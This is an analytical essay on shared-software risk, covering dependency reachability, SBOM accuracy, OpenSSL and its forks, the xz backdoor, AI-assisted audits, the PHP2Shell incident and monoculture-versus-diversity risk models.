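| dom4j | 47,820 | 1,438 |

Alexopoulos and colleagues found a similar drop for a 2023 flaw in OpenSSL. Of the 100,000 most popular Python packages, 241 bundled the affected part of OpenSSL, and 179 of these appeared vulnerable from the version number. But Linux distributions often add security fixes to old versions, so a patched copy can look vulnerable. Tracing exactly where each copy came from reduced the count to 102, and only 6 packages had a path from their Python code to the flawed function. Across nine flaws in different libraries, 3,831 packages had pinned a vulnerable version of a dependency, and 312 of them could reach the flaw.

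In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) manually checked the alerts from two popular scanners and found that 92 percent were false, mostly because the program never used the flawed code. False alarms at this rate waste developers' time and lead them to ignore warnings. Checking which functions the programs used removed 62 percent of the false alarms. Out of 100 alerts, that would leave 8 real ones and about 35 false ones, provided the check did not discard any real ones.

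That condition may not hold, because call graphs miss calls. In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) ran two Python programs and recorded which functions were executed. An analysis tool had marked 123 functions in the first program as unreachable, but 113 of them ran. In the second, 19 of 24 ran. The tool failed to follow calls to functions stored in variables, which are common in Python. A missed call also hides any functions reached only through it. Adding four missing links to the call graph made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

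The researchers chose programs because the tool disagreed with a call graph made by hand, so their error rates do not apply to Python programs in general, let alone to Java. Mir and colleagues' count is probably still too low, but missed calls alone do not easily explain the gap between it and the dependency counts. Even if they had found only one in ten affected releases, the true share would be 12 percent of releases with a flawed dependency, still far below what the dependency counts suggest.

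Low averages are less reassuring for the flaws that matter most. Programs use Log4j to write log messages, which is what triggered Log4Shell. Similarly, a server that used a vulnerable version of OpenSSL for its connections answered heartbeat requests without its programmers asking for that feature. A flaw in a function that nearly every user of a library needs can therefore affect most of the programs that contain the library. Reachability analysis helps decide which alerts to handle first, but a negative result is a weak reason to leave a serious flaw unrepaired.

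### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product and their versions. When someone announces a flaw in a library, a company with accurate SBOMs can search them for the library instead of asking every supplier. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, 2026) reports that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will make SBOMs mandatory from December 2027.

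Software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the packages a program contains, are often unreliable. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) compared 55,444 SBOMs that six tools had produced for 3,287 projects. For some programming languages, the tools agreed on only about 8 to 13 percent of the packages. Zhou and colleagues attribute such disagreements mainly to the input. A project file gives only direct dependencies and acceptable version ranges, so the tools have to infer the indirect dependencies and exact versions. When they supplied lock files, which record these details, for 2,414 projects, the tools produced accurate and consistent lists.

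Prado compared three tools using the lock files of more than 3,000 JavaScript and Rust projects and still found systematic differences, despite the better input. The tools were built on different assumptions about which dependencies belong on the list and how to name them. Two companies could therefore describe the same product differently without either making a mistake, and Prado wants future standards to set common rules.

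A lock file is also an incomplete standard for checking a component list, because it contains only what the package manager installed. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) criticizes earlier evaluations for counting only those items as components. A list could get a perfect score in such an evaluation and still omit all copied source code. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* cites an estimate that dependency analysis can discover only 2.43 percent of copy-based reuse.

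SBOMs can also omit bundled libraries. Since September 2025, auditwheel, a common tool for preparing Python packages, has been able to write SBOMs for the libraries it copies into them. According to Alexopoulos and colleagues, it lists only libraries that come from an operating system's packages, not those the developers compiled themselves. A company can search SBOMs for OpenSSL to find some of the copies quickly, but it can't assume a product is safe because its SBOM doesn't list OpenSSL.

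## Records of whether shared code becomes safer

A company that uses a common library instead of writing its own accepts the risk of a shared flaw. In return, it expects that outsiders will examine the code and that whoever finds a mistake can fix it once for everybody. Few outsiders examined OpenSSL closely until the Heartbleed flaw made it famous. People have since searched it much harder, lately with AI, and have found flaws more than 20 years old. But every published fix also shows attackers where to find the flaw, and they sometimes start exploiting it within hours.

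### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

In 2014 much of the web relied on OpenSSL, which had one full-time developer. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's money, described its finances in *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride* (2014), a blog post published shortly after the Heartbleed announcement. Donations usually came to about $2,000 a year, and most of the other income came from consulting. Heartbleed prompted about 200 donations totaling $9,000. Marquess thought the library needed at least six full-time developers.

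The larger sums came from companies that had been using the code for free. The Linux Foundation set up a fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others each promised it $100,000 a year for three years. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an outside audit.

*The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (James Walden, 2020) measured how OpenSSL changed after the Heartbleed vulnerability was disclosed in 2014. By the end of 2016, developers were making three times as many changes per month, the code had become less complex, and the project had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Walden concluded that a low vulnerability count may only mean that hardly anyone is looking, so the count alone would wrongly suggest that OpenSSL had become much less secure.

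### What the forks escaped

Some programmers preferred to fork OpenSSL, which means copying its code and developing the copy separately. Developers of the operating system OpenBSD started LibreSSL in April 2014 and deleted about 90,000 lines of code in the first week. Google announced BoringSSL two months later, after years of maintaining its own set of changes to OpenSSL.

Whether the forks escaped a later flaw depended mostly on when OpenSSL's programmers had written the code and whether the forks had kept it:

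- In 2016, researchers showed that attackers could use SSL 2, a protocol from the 1990s, to decrypt modern connections to the same server. Both forks had already deleted SSL 2.
- In March 2022, OpenSSL fixed a function for calculating square roots that could run forever, so that a malformed certificate could freeze a server. The function was older than the forks, and all three libraries had the bug.
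- In November 2022, OpenSSL fixed a memory error in its handling of international email addresses in certificates. It had added that code in version 3.0, so both forks escaped, and so did everyone still using OpenSSL 1.1.1.

Three libraries with a common ancestor therefore give less protection than three written separately. Deleting old features helped more than the forking itself, and OpenSSL could have deleted them without a fork. Forking also means that three teams now have to repair any flaw in the code they still share.

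### Which mistakes a safer language or a proof prevents

In *Why Does Cryptographic Software Fail?* (2014), Lazar, Chen and colleagues classified 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities and found that 17 percent were in cryptographic libraries and 83 percent were in programs that misused them. This supports using shared libraries, provided they are hard to misuse.

For *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), Blessing, Specter and Weitzner studied vulnerabilities in eight cryptographic libraries. Only 27 percent were in the cryptography itself, while 37 percent were memory errors like Heartbleed. More complex libraries also tended to have more vulnerabilities, which supports LibreSSL's decision to delete code.

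Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. If a Rust program tries to copy 16,384 bytes out of a 20-byte message, it stops with an error instead of sending whatever comes next in memory. Google reported in 2025 that memory errors had fallen from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20 percent, as its programmers wrote more new code in memory-safe languages. Such a language would not have prevented Debian's weak keys or ROCA, because those flaws were in how the programs generated keys, not in how they handled memory.

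In 2022, Nicky Mouha found a memory error in the reference code for SHA-3, a standard hash function. The algorithm's designers had written that code, and Python and PHP had copied it. The error had been there since 2011. Python's developers have since replaced their standard hash functions with code from HACL*, a verified library that Firefox also uses. Verified code comes with a computer-checked proof that it calculates what its specification requires. The proof rules out this kind of error, but it would not reveal a weakness in the algorithm.

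### The xz backdoor

Attackers also have a reason to plant flaws in shared components. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that Lasse Collin maintained without pay. In 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan started sending Collin useful improvements. The following year, other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should accept help. Collin replied that the project was a hobby and mentioned mental health problems. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and eventually gained the right to publish releases.

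The releases of February and March 2024 contained a backdoor. Jia Tan had hidden most of it in compressed test files, which reviewers had little reason to open. The script that extracted it was in the download package but not in the public source code, so anyone who read only the public code would have missed the script.

The backdoor targeted SSH, although the standard SSH server doesn't use XZ Utils. Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions had changed the server to report its status to systemd, the program that starts and stops services. The systemd library loaded the XZ library, and the backdoor replaced the function that checks RSA signatures at login. Only someone with a particular private key could use the backdoor to run commands on the machine, so no internet scan could test for it.

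Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring the speed of a database on a test version of Debian when logins started taking half a second longer. He also remembered odd warnings from Valgrind, the tool whose warnings had led Debian's maintainer to remove the randomness from OpenSSL in 2006. He traced the delay and the warnings to the backdoor in the XZ library and published the finding on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several distributions, but not the stable versions of Debian or Red Hat that most servers run.

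Freund could investigate because the code and build process were open, which is an advantage of open source. But the discovery was also lucky, since a backdoor that started faster might have reached the stable versions. Paying maintainers would make this kind of pressure less effective. Paid audits of the public code might not have helped, because the crucial script wasn't in it.

### What AI has found in cryptographic libraries

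The security company AISLE used AI to find all 12 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced on 27 January 2026. OpenSSL rated one of them high, one moderate and ten low. Three dated from about 2000 or earlier, so they had gone unnoticed despite the audits and extra staff that followed Heartbleed. In September, *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL* (Kovacs, 2026) reported another dozen or so vulnerabilities in OpenSSL and a similar number in wolfSSL, a separately developed library. Some of these were high severity.

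In *AI meets Cryptography 1*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe seven flaws in CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental cryptographic library. Their company, zkSecurity, sells the AI auditing tool zkao, so it had an interest in good results. But Cloudflare fixed all seven flaws and gave its own severity ratings.

| Flaw in CIRCL | AI's rating | Cloudflare's rating | Found with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding errors in shares of an RSA key | Critical | Low | Claude Opus 4.6 |
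| A prover can choose how strictly its own proof is checked | High | Low | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| No check that the messages under a combined signature differ | Medium | High | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Confusion of positive and negative numbers in a proof | High | Low | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Faulty check of keys shared in advance | Medium | Medium (duplicate report) | GPT-5.3 |
| 64-bit integers used in combining RSA shares | High | Medium | Claude Opus 4.6 |
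| Access rules that fail to restrict who can decrypt | Critical | Critical | zkao |

The two general-purpose models worked with instructions from zkSecurity's experts, and people checked every finding. The AI overstated the severity of four flaws and understated that of one, so its ratings are a poor guide to which flaws to fix first.

The first flaw was a rounding error. CIRCL can split an RSA key among several people so that a certain number of them must cooperate to sign. To calculate each person's share, it raises that person's number to various powers. The code did this in a format that stores only 53 significant bits, so it could round results above 2⁵³, about 9 × 10¹⁵. With 100 people, 27 of whom must cooperate, the largest power is 100²⁶, or 10⁵². The rounding makes the shares wrong, and the group may be unable to sign. Cloudflare writes CIRCL mainly in Go, a memory-safe language,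 but memory safety does not prevent rounding errors.

### What a count of flaws can tell

OpenSSL listed three vulnerabilities for 2020, and AISLE alone found 12 for a single announcement in 2026. An increase in reported flaws can come from worse code or better searching. The flaws AISLE found were old, which suggests better searching.

Counts of reports are an even worse measure of safety than counts of confirmed flaws, because AI has made reports easy to write. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, wrote that since 1 July the team behind the programming language PHP had published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Ruling out a nonexistent crash takes as long as confirming a real one.

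A method ecologists use to count fish gives a better estimate of how many flaws are left. Suppose one search of a library finds 12 flaws and a second finds 10, including 6 that the first also found. The second search found half of the first search's flaws, so if the searches were independent, it probably found about half of all the flaws. That would mean there are about 20 in total, with 4 left to find. If only one flaw had turned up in both searches, the estimate would be 120, with 99 left.

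When two groups find the same flaw at about the same time, as happened with Heartbleed, it is weak evidence that few flaws remain in the code, but it also suggests that the flaw would be hard to keep secret. An estimate of the remaining flaws based on this overlap will be too low if both searches find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, as two AI models with similar training may well do.

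### PHP2Shell: two years from first sign to repair

WordPress, Drupal and many other website systems are written in PHP. Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, cites an estimate that PHP runs on about 70 percent of websites whose server language is known. These sites share the program that executes PHP code. In October 2026 the program's developers fixed two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a server without a password.

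Both flaws concern what happens when a request fails. PHP limits how much memory a request may use. With one flaw, if a request hit that limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave some internal data half finished and later treat it as complete. With the other, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing to memory from an earlier request, so that the next request used memory PHP had already released. An attacker who controls the contents of that memory can run their own code on the server.

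The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes the delay in fixing the memory-limit flaw. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first outside audit in years, which produced 2 high-severity, 6 medium-severity, 9 low-severity and 10 informational findings (Openwall, 2025). While fixing one of them, a developer noticed the first signs of the flaw. The security team drafted several repairs, but each would have broken existing programs, given attackers a new way to crash servers, or required changes to many extensions that other people maintain. Nobody had a working attack, and the team made decisions by consensus. Work stopped and restarted for months, in what the foundation called "a structural failure".

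So many programs depended on PHP that almost any repair would have broken some of them. Being able to fix a flaw in one place helps only if the maintainers can agree on the fix.

AI-assisted researchers ended the delay. The security firm Calif started an audit on 30 July 2026 under an OpenAI programme for open-source software. On 11 August it reported an attack based on the memory-limit flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. The security firm Wiz followed with its own report on 24 August. PHP's developers had scanned the code with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but the danger became clear only with the August reports. A single AI scan is therefore weak evidence that code is safe.

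### The leak and the attacks

The plan was to give large hosting companies the repair before announcing it. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) describes how this went wrong. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the catalogue numbers of the two flaws started circulating online with an exaggerated severity score. Five hours later, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, and copies spread after it deleted the original. The developers moved the release from 22 to 21 October. They did not publish immediately because Linux distributions were still preparing the packages that many users needed to update easily.

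Ondřej Surý, a volunteer who has packaged PHP since version 5, was one of the people preparing packages. According to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026), Surý said that some administrators would not have been skilled enough to install the update without that work.

Some operators switched their websites off while they waited. Xinhua's *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe* (2026) reports that Finland suspended online government services, and that the Dutch cybersecurity agency and Oxford City Council took their sites down. Shutting down a site protects it completely, but its users lose the service, as they would in a successful attack.

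Attackers tried the flaws even before the leak. On 17 October, Amazon recorded an attempt against one of its honeypots (decoy computers that record attacks). Matthew Prince of Cloudflare reported thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it. But few attempts succeeded. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October one group had counted over 50,000 attack requests from more than 600 addresses. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins, all on a honeypot that Karimi had deliberately made easy to attack.

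Few victims were confirmed at first. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes the company Dream. Its researchers found traces of an apparently Chinese campaign that had used AI and taken full control of 25 servers, some in a network linked to the US government. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports 24 firewalls.

Tsai also links to an explanation for the low number, which is that the attacker has to get several requests handled in the same place in the server's memory, and on a busy site other visitors' requests interfere. This obstacle may not last, because the security firm Trail of Bits has described an unpublished attack that works on ordinary servers under load. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credits both luck and the advance distribution of the patch. Neither helps the many servers that still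 have the flaw.

The repair was also incomplete. Two days after it came out, somebody published another PHP flaw that allowed attackers to run code. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reports that the developers announced a fix on 19 November, almost four weeks later. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, counts seven critical flaws in the November updates, including one that the PHP2Shell repair had left.

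### The race between patch and attack

Attackers can find the flaw a patch fixes by comparing the new code with the old. In 2002, operators had six weeks to repair the OpenSSL hole before the Slapper worm appeared. UT Austin's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) describes a flaw in WordPress that attackers were trying to use about 90 minutes after the patch came out on 17 July 2026. At the pace of Rescorla's 2002 curve, operators would have repaired about a quarter of one percent of servers in that time. Even an administrator who reads every announcement is now likely to patch after attacks have begun.

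Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before a patch reveals it. In April 2026, a flaw in cPanel, a program that hosting companies use to manage websites, let attackers bypass the login. cPanel's *CVE-2026-41940* states that the company released a fix about 28 hours after confirming a report and that over 98 percent of servers now have an updated version. But according to webhosting.today (2026), attackers had been using the flaw for 64 days before the patch. Two days after the patch, 44,000 internet addresses had servers that were probably compromised, and by 4 May about 2,000 did. When attackers already know of a flaw, it is clearly good for defenders to search faster, since delay helps only the attackers.

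For flaws nobody is exploiting yet, the benefit depends on who gets the repair first. Telling large hosting companies in advance protects many sites at once, but each extra company might leak the flaw. If 50 organisations know about it and each has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. A long embargo also gives others more time to find the flaw. PHP's embargo lasted 71 days from Calif's report, and the attempt on 17 October may have come from someone who had found the flaw independently.

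Preparation helps the people outside that circle. Deniz secured more than 300 websites within 24 hours, largely because a list of which servers ran which version of PHP already existed (*php2shell*, 2026). People running older versions had a harder time because PHP's developers published limited fixes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 only as source code, and the flaw goes back to version 5.4.

The records support searching for more flaws, as long as someone also pays for the repairs. AI companies and others now pay for much of the searching, but Whittaker reports that PHP gets a growing number of bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* notes that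 the signatories committed no money and set no deadlines.

Installing every new release immediately doesn't fully solve the problem either. Someone who did that in March 2024 could have installed the xz backdoor. But waiting is also risky, since a month's delay in October 2026 left a published PHP vulnerability unpatched. Debian's stable version avoids much of this conflict by releasing security fixes quickly and holding back other changes. But somebody has to adapt each fix to the older code, and for widely used software that person may be a volunteer.

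## Theory of when shared software raises the risk and when it lowers it

If half of all PHP websites had used another language, the PHP2Shell flaws would have threatened half as many sites, but attackers would have had two languages to search for flaws. Variety lowers the chance that everything fails at once but raises the chance that something fails. Which effect matters more depends largely on whether an attacker who gets into one system can reach the others from there. Security researchers have argued about variety since 2003, when the shared component that worried them most was Microsoft Windows.

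### The dispute over Windows

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger, Schneier and colleagues, 2003) argued that the near-monopoly of Windows endangered society. It argued that only two kinds of attack could threaten a whole country. The first hits something unique and indispensable, such as the computer that handles emergency calls, but a country knows which machines these are and can pay to guard them. The second is a cascade, in which each infected machine infects others. The Nimda and Slammer worms had spread fast this way because nearly all the computers they reached had the same flaws.

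Spare machines are the usual protection against failures such as a worn-out disk, but they don't help against a cascade if they have the same flaw as the machines they replace. Geer and colleagues concluded that only different kinds of machine would help, just as a farmer who grows several crops doesn't lose all of them to one blight. They wanted governments to set an example in their own purchasing and to treat competition policy as part of security policy.

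A trade association that had argued against Microsoft during its antitrust case published the report. According to eWeek's *Security experts debate danger of computing monoculture*, Geer said he lost his job at @stake, a security company that did business with Microsoft, because of the report.

Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft replied to Geer in a magazine exchange, *Monoculture* (2003), that diversity costs money. An airline standardizes its fleet because uniform aircraft are cheaper to buy, fly and maintain, even though a single design fault could ground them all. Marcus Ranum, an early developer of firewalls, called the whole concept of a software monoculture "ridiculous" in a mailing-list message (Ranum, 2005). He cited the many versions of Linux as evidence that variety greatly increases administration costs.

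By December 2010 Schneier had partly changed his mind. He still thought monocultures were dangerous, but in *Software Monoculture* he found three flaws in the argument of the report he had signed. First, computers are less alike than the potatoes that failed in the Irish famine, because two machines with the same operating system can have different firewalls, settings and patches. Ranum had made this point in 2003. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, Schneier thought the report had underestimated the drawbacks of diversity, since a company with experts on one system may have only mediocre administrators for two. Third, South American farmers traditionally grew hundreds of kinds of potato, but a company with two or three operating systems gains little variety and lets attackers choose which one to attack.

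The Storm figure isn't very reassuring, because CrowdStrike's faulty update also affected less than one percent of Windows machines and still grounded airlines. One of Schneier's readers had a good answer to the point about cost, suggesting that each company could standardize on one system but that different companies could choose different ones, as farmers do with potatoes.

Securosis, a security research firm, summarized a reply that Ranum wrote in 2010. The firm accepted his conclusion but thought some of his reasons were shaky, including the point that people patch at different times. Its own reasons were that companies had become good at recovering from attacks and that small vendors make the same kinds of programming mistakes as large ones.

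Geer still considered monocultures dangerous after Heartbleed. In Lawfare's *Heartbleed as Metaphor* (2014), he wrote that only monocultures make internet-wide failures possible, and that Heartbleed had been costly even though OpenSSL was not universal. He now worried less about Windows than about routers and other small devices that nobody updates. He proposed three remedies: installing fewer new systems for a while, making vendors prove that a product is harmless before they sell it, or recovering so fast that nobody notices the failure. As Schneier did with floods, he warned that comparisons with metal fatigue in aircraft fail when there is an intelligent opponent.

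### Why a small correlation matters

Suppose each of n computers fails within a year with probability p. On average, np fail, whether or not they share software. Sharing changes the spread around that average, which statisticians measure by the variance or its square root, the standard deviation.

Each computer contributes p(1 − p) to the variance. If the correlation between any two computers is r, each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds another r × p(1 − p). The total is

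variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The burglaries and floods in Schneier's insurance comparison are the two extremes of this formula. For 10,000 computers with a 1 percent risk each, it gives:

| Correlation r | Average failures per year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (burglaries) | 100 | about 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 100 |
| 1 (floods) | 100 | about 995 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard deviation of the number of failures among 10,000 computers ten times as large as it would be if failures were independent. When one computer fails, the chance that any particular other one fails in the same year rises only from 1 percent to about 2 percent, but every computer belongs to 9,999 pairs, so the small effects add up. Adding computers barely reduces the standard deviation relative to the average. Among a million computers, the average is 10,000 failures, and the standard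 deviation is about 100 if failures are independent but 9,950 if the correlation is 0.01.

Knowing p and r exactly is not enough to tell how bad the worst year will be. In one population of 10,000 computers, half the years might bring no failures and the other half about 200. In another, about 99 computers might fail in an ordinary year, and all 10,000 might fail together once in 10,000 years. Both populations average 100 failures a year, with a correlation of about 0.01. A few decades of records would be enough to recognize the first pattern, but records of the second would almost certainly show only about 99 independent failures a year, with no sign that all the computers could fail at once.

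The formula also assumes that p stays the same when people share software. Schneier disputed this in 2010 because he expected experts to make a common system safer. Attackers may make it less safe by searching harder for flaws. The records in the previous section show that both happen, but not which effect is larger.

### Several versions instead of one

Suppose a company divides its computers equally among k versions of a program, and each version has a probability p of a disastrous flaw in a given year. If the flaws are independent, all versions fail together with probability pᵏ, and at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The case of two certificate algorithms, where an attacker needed only one to fail, followed the same rule. With p at 10 percent:

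| Versions | All fail | At least one fails | Average share of computers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 65.1% | 10% |

The last column never changes because variety by itself doesn't reduce the average loss. It replaces a rare large loss with frequent small ones. Bradner (2004) described a company that used operating systems from ten vendors, with no code in common, so that a new virus would threaten only about a tenth of its machines. Such variety is worth paying for if losing every machine is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of them, as it would be for a hospital that can manage with 90 percent of its computers but not with none.

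The table assumes that the versions fail independently. The next section describes experiments that tested this assumption with separately written programs. Even programs with no code in common may follow the same standard or call the same library. If such a shared part has a 1 percent chance of making all three versions fail, the chance of total loss is at least 1 percent, ten times the figure in the table. In a comment on Schneier's 2010 essay, a reader suggested OpenSSL as an example of software used on different operating systems. In 2014, the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL affected computers running several of those systems.

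Counting versions is also misleading if most people use the same one. Neti, Somayaji and Locasto, in *Software diversity* (2012), borrowed measures of diversity from ecology. One of these starts with the probability that two randomly chosen computers run the same system. In their 2011 data, three desktop operating systems had market shares of 91, 6 and 3 percent, so the probability is

0.91² + 0.06² + 0.03² = 0.83

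The effective number of systems is the reciprocal of the sum of the squared market shares. For the three operating systems it was 1.2, so they provided only slightly more variety than a single system would have. The three browsers had shares of 56, 23 and 21 percent, which gives an effective number of 2.4. Researchers can measure market shares fairly well, but the effective number doesn't account for flaws that different products share.

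### When one breach opens the network

The table treats losing one version as a partial loss, but an attacker who controls one computer may be able to use it to take over the others, whatever software they run. As one of Schneier's readers put it, some early aeroplanes with two engines were more dangerous than those with one, because they needed both to stay in the air.

Let s be the chance that an attacker who has broken at least one version can then reach everything. The probability of total loss with k versions is

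s[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] + (1 − s)pᵏ

Suppose a company runs several versions of a program, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being breached, and a breach of one version sometimes spreads to all the others. With one version, the chance that every machine is breached is 10 percent. With three versions, it is 0.1 percent if breaches never spread, 5.5 percent if they spread a fifth of the time and 27.1 percent if they always spread. Three versions are therefore safer than one only if breaches spread less than about 37 percent of the time. With ten versions, the limit is about 15 percent. When each version's chance of being breached is small, the limit is close to one divided by the number of versions, so a company that wants more variety also needs stronger barriers between its machines.

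The risk also depends on what the attacker wants. If any one of three web servers can keep a shop open, an attacker who wants to close it must disable all three. If each server holds a copy of the customer database, a thief needs to break into only one, so the extra servers give the thief more chances.

According to a column in Communications of the ACM, variety probably doesn't help even with outages. Two different pumps make a plant more reliable because either can do the whole job and they don't depend on each other. Computer systems seldom have such substitutes. When a Canadian tax system failed, a working Irish system on another operating system would not have helped Canadians file their returns. The column also warns that different systems have to work together, and mismatches between them can cause new failures. These are strong objections to the idea that buying a second system is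 enough to make an organization safer. They don't refute Geer's case for variety across a country, because Irish taxpayers would still have been better off than if both systems had failed.

Companies can measure s more easily than p. They can give hired testers access to one computer and see how far the testers get. But every new account or shared password can change the result.

### Advice to the US Air Force

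In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to put almost exactly the same operating system and programs on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University gathered 18 speakers to discuss the risks. (Fred Schneider is not Bruce Schneier, although both write about monocultures.) Birman and Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported that the answer depends on the kind of attack:

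- A configuration attack exploits a mistake in how someone set up a computer. A monoculture helps, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully and install it everywhere. With thousands of different setups, some are almost certain to be wrong.
- A technology attack exploits a mistake in the software itself. A monoculture makes this worse, because one exploit works everywhere.
- A trust attack starts from a computer that others trust. Variety makes this worse, because the attacker can look for the weakest kind of machine and start there.

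Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead because they believed configuration attacks were the most common kind. They expected attackers to turn to technology attacks once the easy configuration mistakes were fixed. They recommended countering these with artificial diversity, which means automatically making random changes to each copy of a program without changing its behaviour. Windows Vista already did this by placing parts of the operating system at random positions in memory. Birman and Schneider recommended countering trust attacks by giving each machine only the access it needs.

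Random placement in memory works because many exploits have to jump to a known address. If there are 256 possible positions and the attacker guesses one, an attack on 10,000 computers takes over about 39 and usually crashes the other 9,961. The Air Force's secrets would be much safer, but most of its computers would crash, possibly during a battle. Random placement would not have stopped Heartbleed, because attackers could get OpenSSL to send out its memory without knowing any address.

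The advice depends on the claim that configuration attacks are common. The participants had no figures to support this, though they thought the NSA probably did. They also knew of no measure of diversity that could predict how well a network would resist a given kind of attack. The three categories are therefore more useful than the recommendation, because an organisation that knows how attackers have been getting into its systems can work out whether uniformity is likely to help.

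### What an attack costs

So far, p has not depended on how many people use a program. But an attacker has to develop an exploit once, at a cost F, before using it on anybody. If each further target costs c and brings in g on average, attacking N targets pays only when

N(g − c) > F

Suppose an exploit costs $200,000, each attempt to use it costs 10 cents, and the average attempt returns 50 cents because most fail. The attacker needs more than 500,000 targets to make a profit. Two million identical computers would yield a profit of $600,000. If they were divided equally among five unrelated products, each exploit would have 400,000 targets and lose the attacker $40,000, so variety would protect every computer by making the attacks unprofitable. With three products, each group would have about 667,000 computers, and attacking any of them would still be profitable.

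Variety may therefore achieve nothing below a threshold, which rises as attacks get cheaper. If AI reduced the cost of an exploit from $200,000 to $20,000, an attacker would need only 50,000 targets, and defenders would need more than 40 products instead of five. Cheaper attacks also weaken the argument that rare software is safe because nobody attacks it.

*A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019) distinguishes attackers who do not care whom they hit from attackers who want a particular victim. Attackers who will hit anyone standardize their methods to gain economies of scale, so the calculation above fits them. An attacker who wants a particular company's secrets adapts the attack to that company and may be willing to pay $200,000 for that one target. Defenders can measure market shares and sometimes know the price of an exploit, but they do not know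 how much a foreign government values a secret.

Defenders have fixed costs too. Suppose a review budget can reduce the yearly chance of a disastrous flaw to 4 percent in one program, or to 8 percent in each of three programs that fail independently. The average yearly loss is then 4 percent of computers with one program and 8 percent with three. The chance of losing at least some computers is also lower with one program, at 4 percent against 22 percent. These figures support what Schneier, borrowing from Mark Twain, called guarding the basket that holds all the eggs. But the chance of losing every computer is 4 percent with one program and 0.05 percent with three. Spending the whole budget on one program can therefore reduce average losses while making a catastrophe more likely.

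### When a worm dies out

Geer and colleagues feared worms most, because worms spread without an attacker after the first infection. Let c be the number of computers an infected machine contacts before somebody cleans or disconnects it, and let v be the share of those computers that have the flaw. Each infected machine then infects cv others on average, and the worm dies out if cv is below 1.

If c is 4, the threshold is a vulnerable share of 25 percent. If 90 percent of computers have the flaw, ten infected machines infect 36 others, those infect about 130, and those infect about 467 more. If only 20 percent have the flaw, ten machines infect eight, those infect about six, and the outbreak ends with about 50 machines infected in all. Unlike in the table of versions, variety here reduces the average loss as well as the variation in losses, because it interrupts the chain of infection.

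In ACM Queue's *The Evolution of Security* (2007), Geer cited simulations at George Mason University in which the risk of a general collapse jumped when about 40 percent of computers were alike. He treated 40 percent as the upper limit of tolerable monoculture. It cannot be a general limit, because the threshold depends on c, the number of contacts a worm makes per infected machine. In the simple model, the threshold is 40 percent only when c is 2.5.

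Suppose a worm tries 1,000 random internet addresses per second for a day before somebody stops it. That is 86.4 million of the 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older numbering system. If a million of those 4.3 billion addresses have vulnerable computers, the first infected machine finds about 20,000 of them. Switching half the computers to another system reduces this to 10,000, which makes hardly any difference. To stop the spread, defenders would need more than 20,000 equally common systems, or would have to stop each infected machine within about four seconds. Windows, macOS and Linux are far too few, but artificial diversity could supply enough variants.

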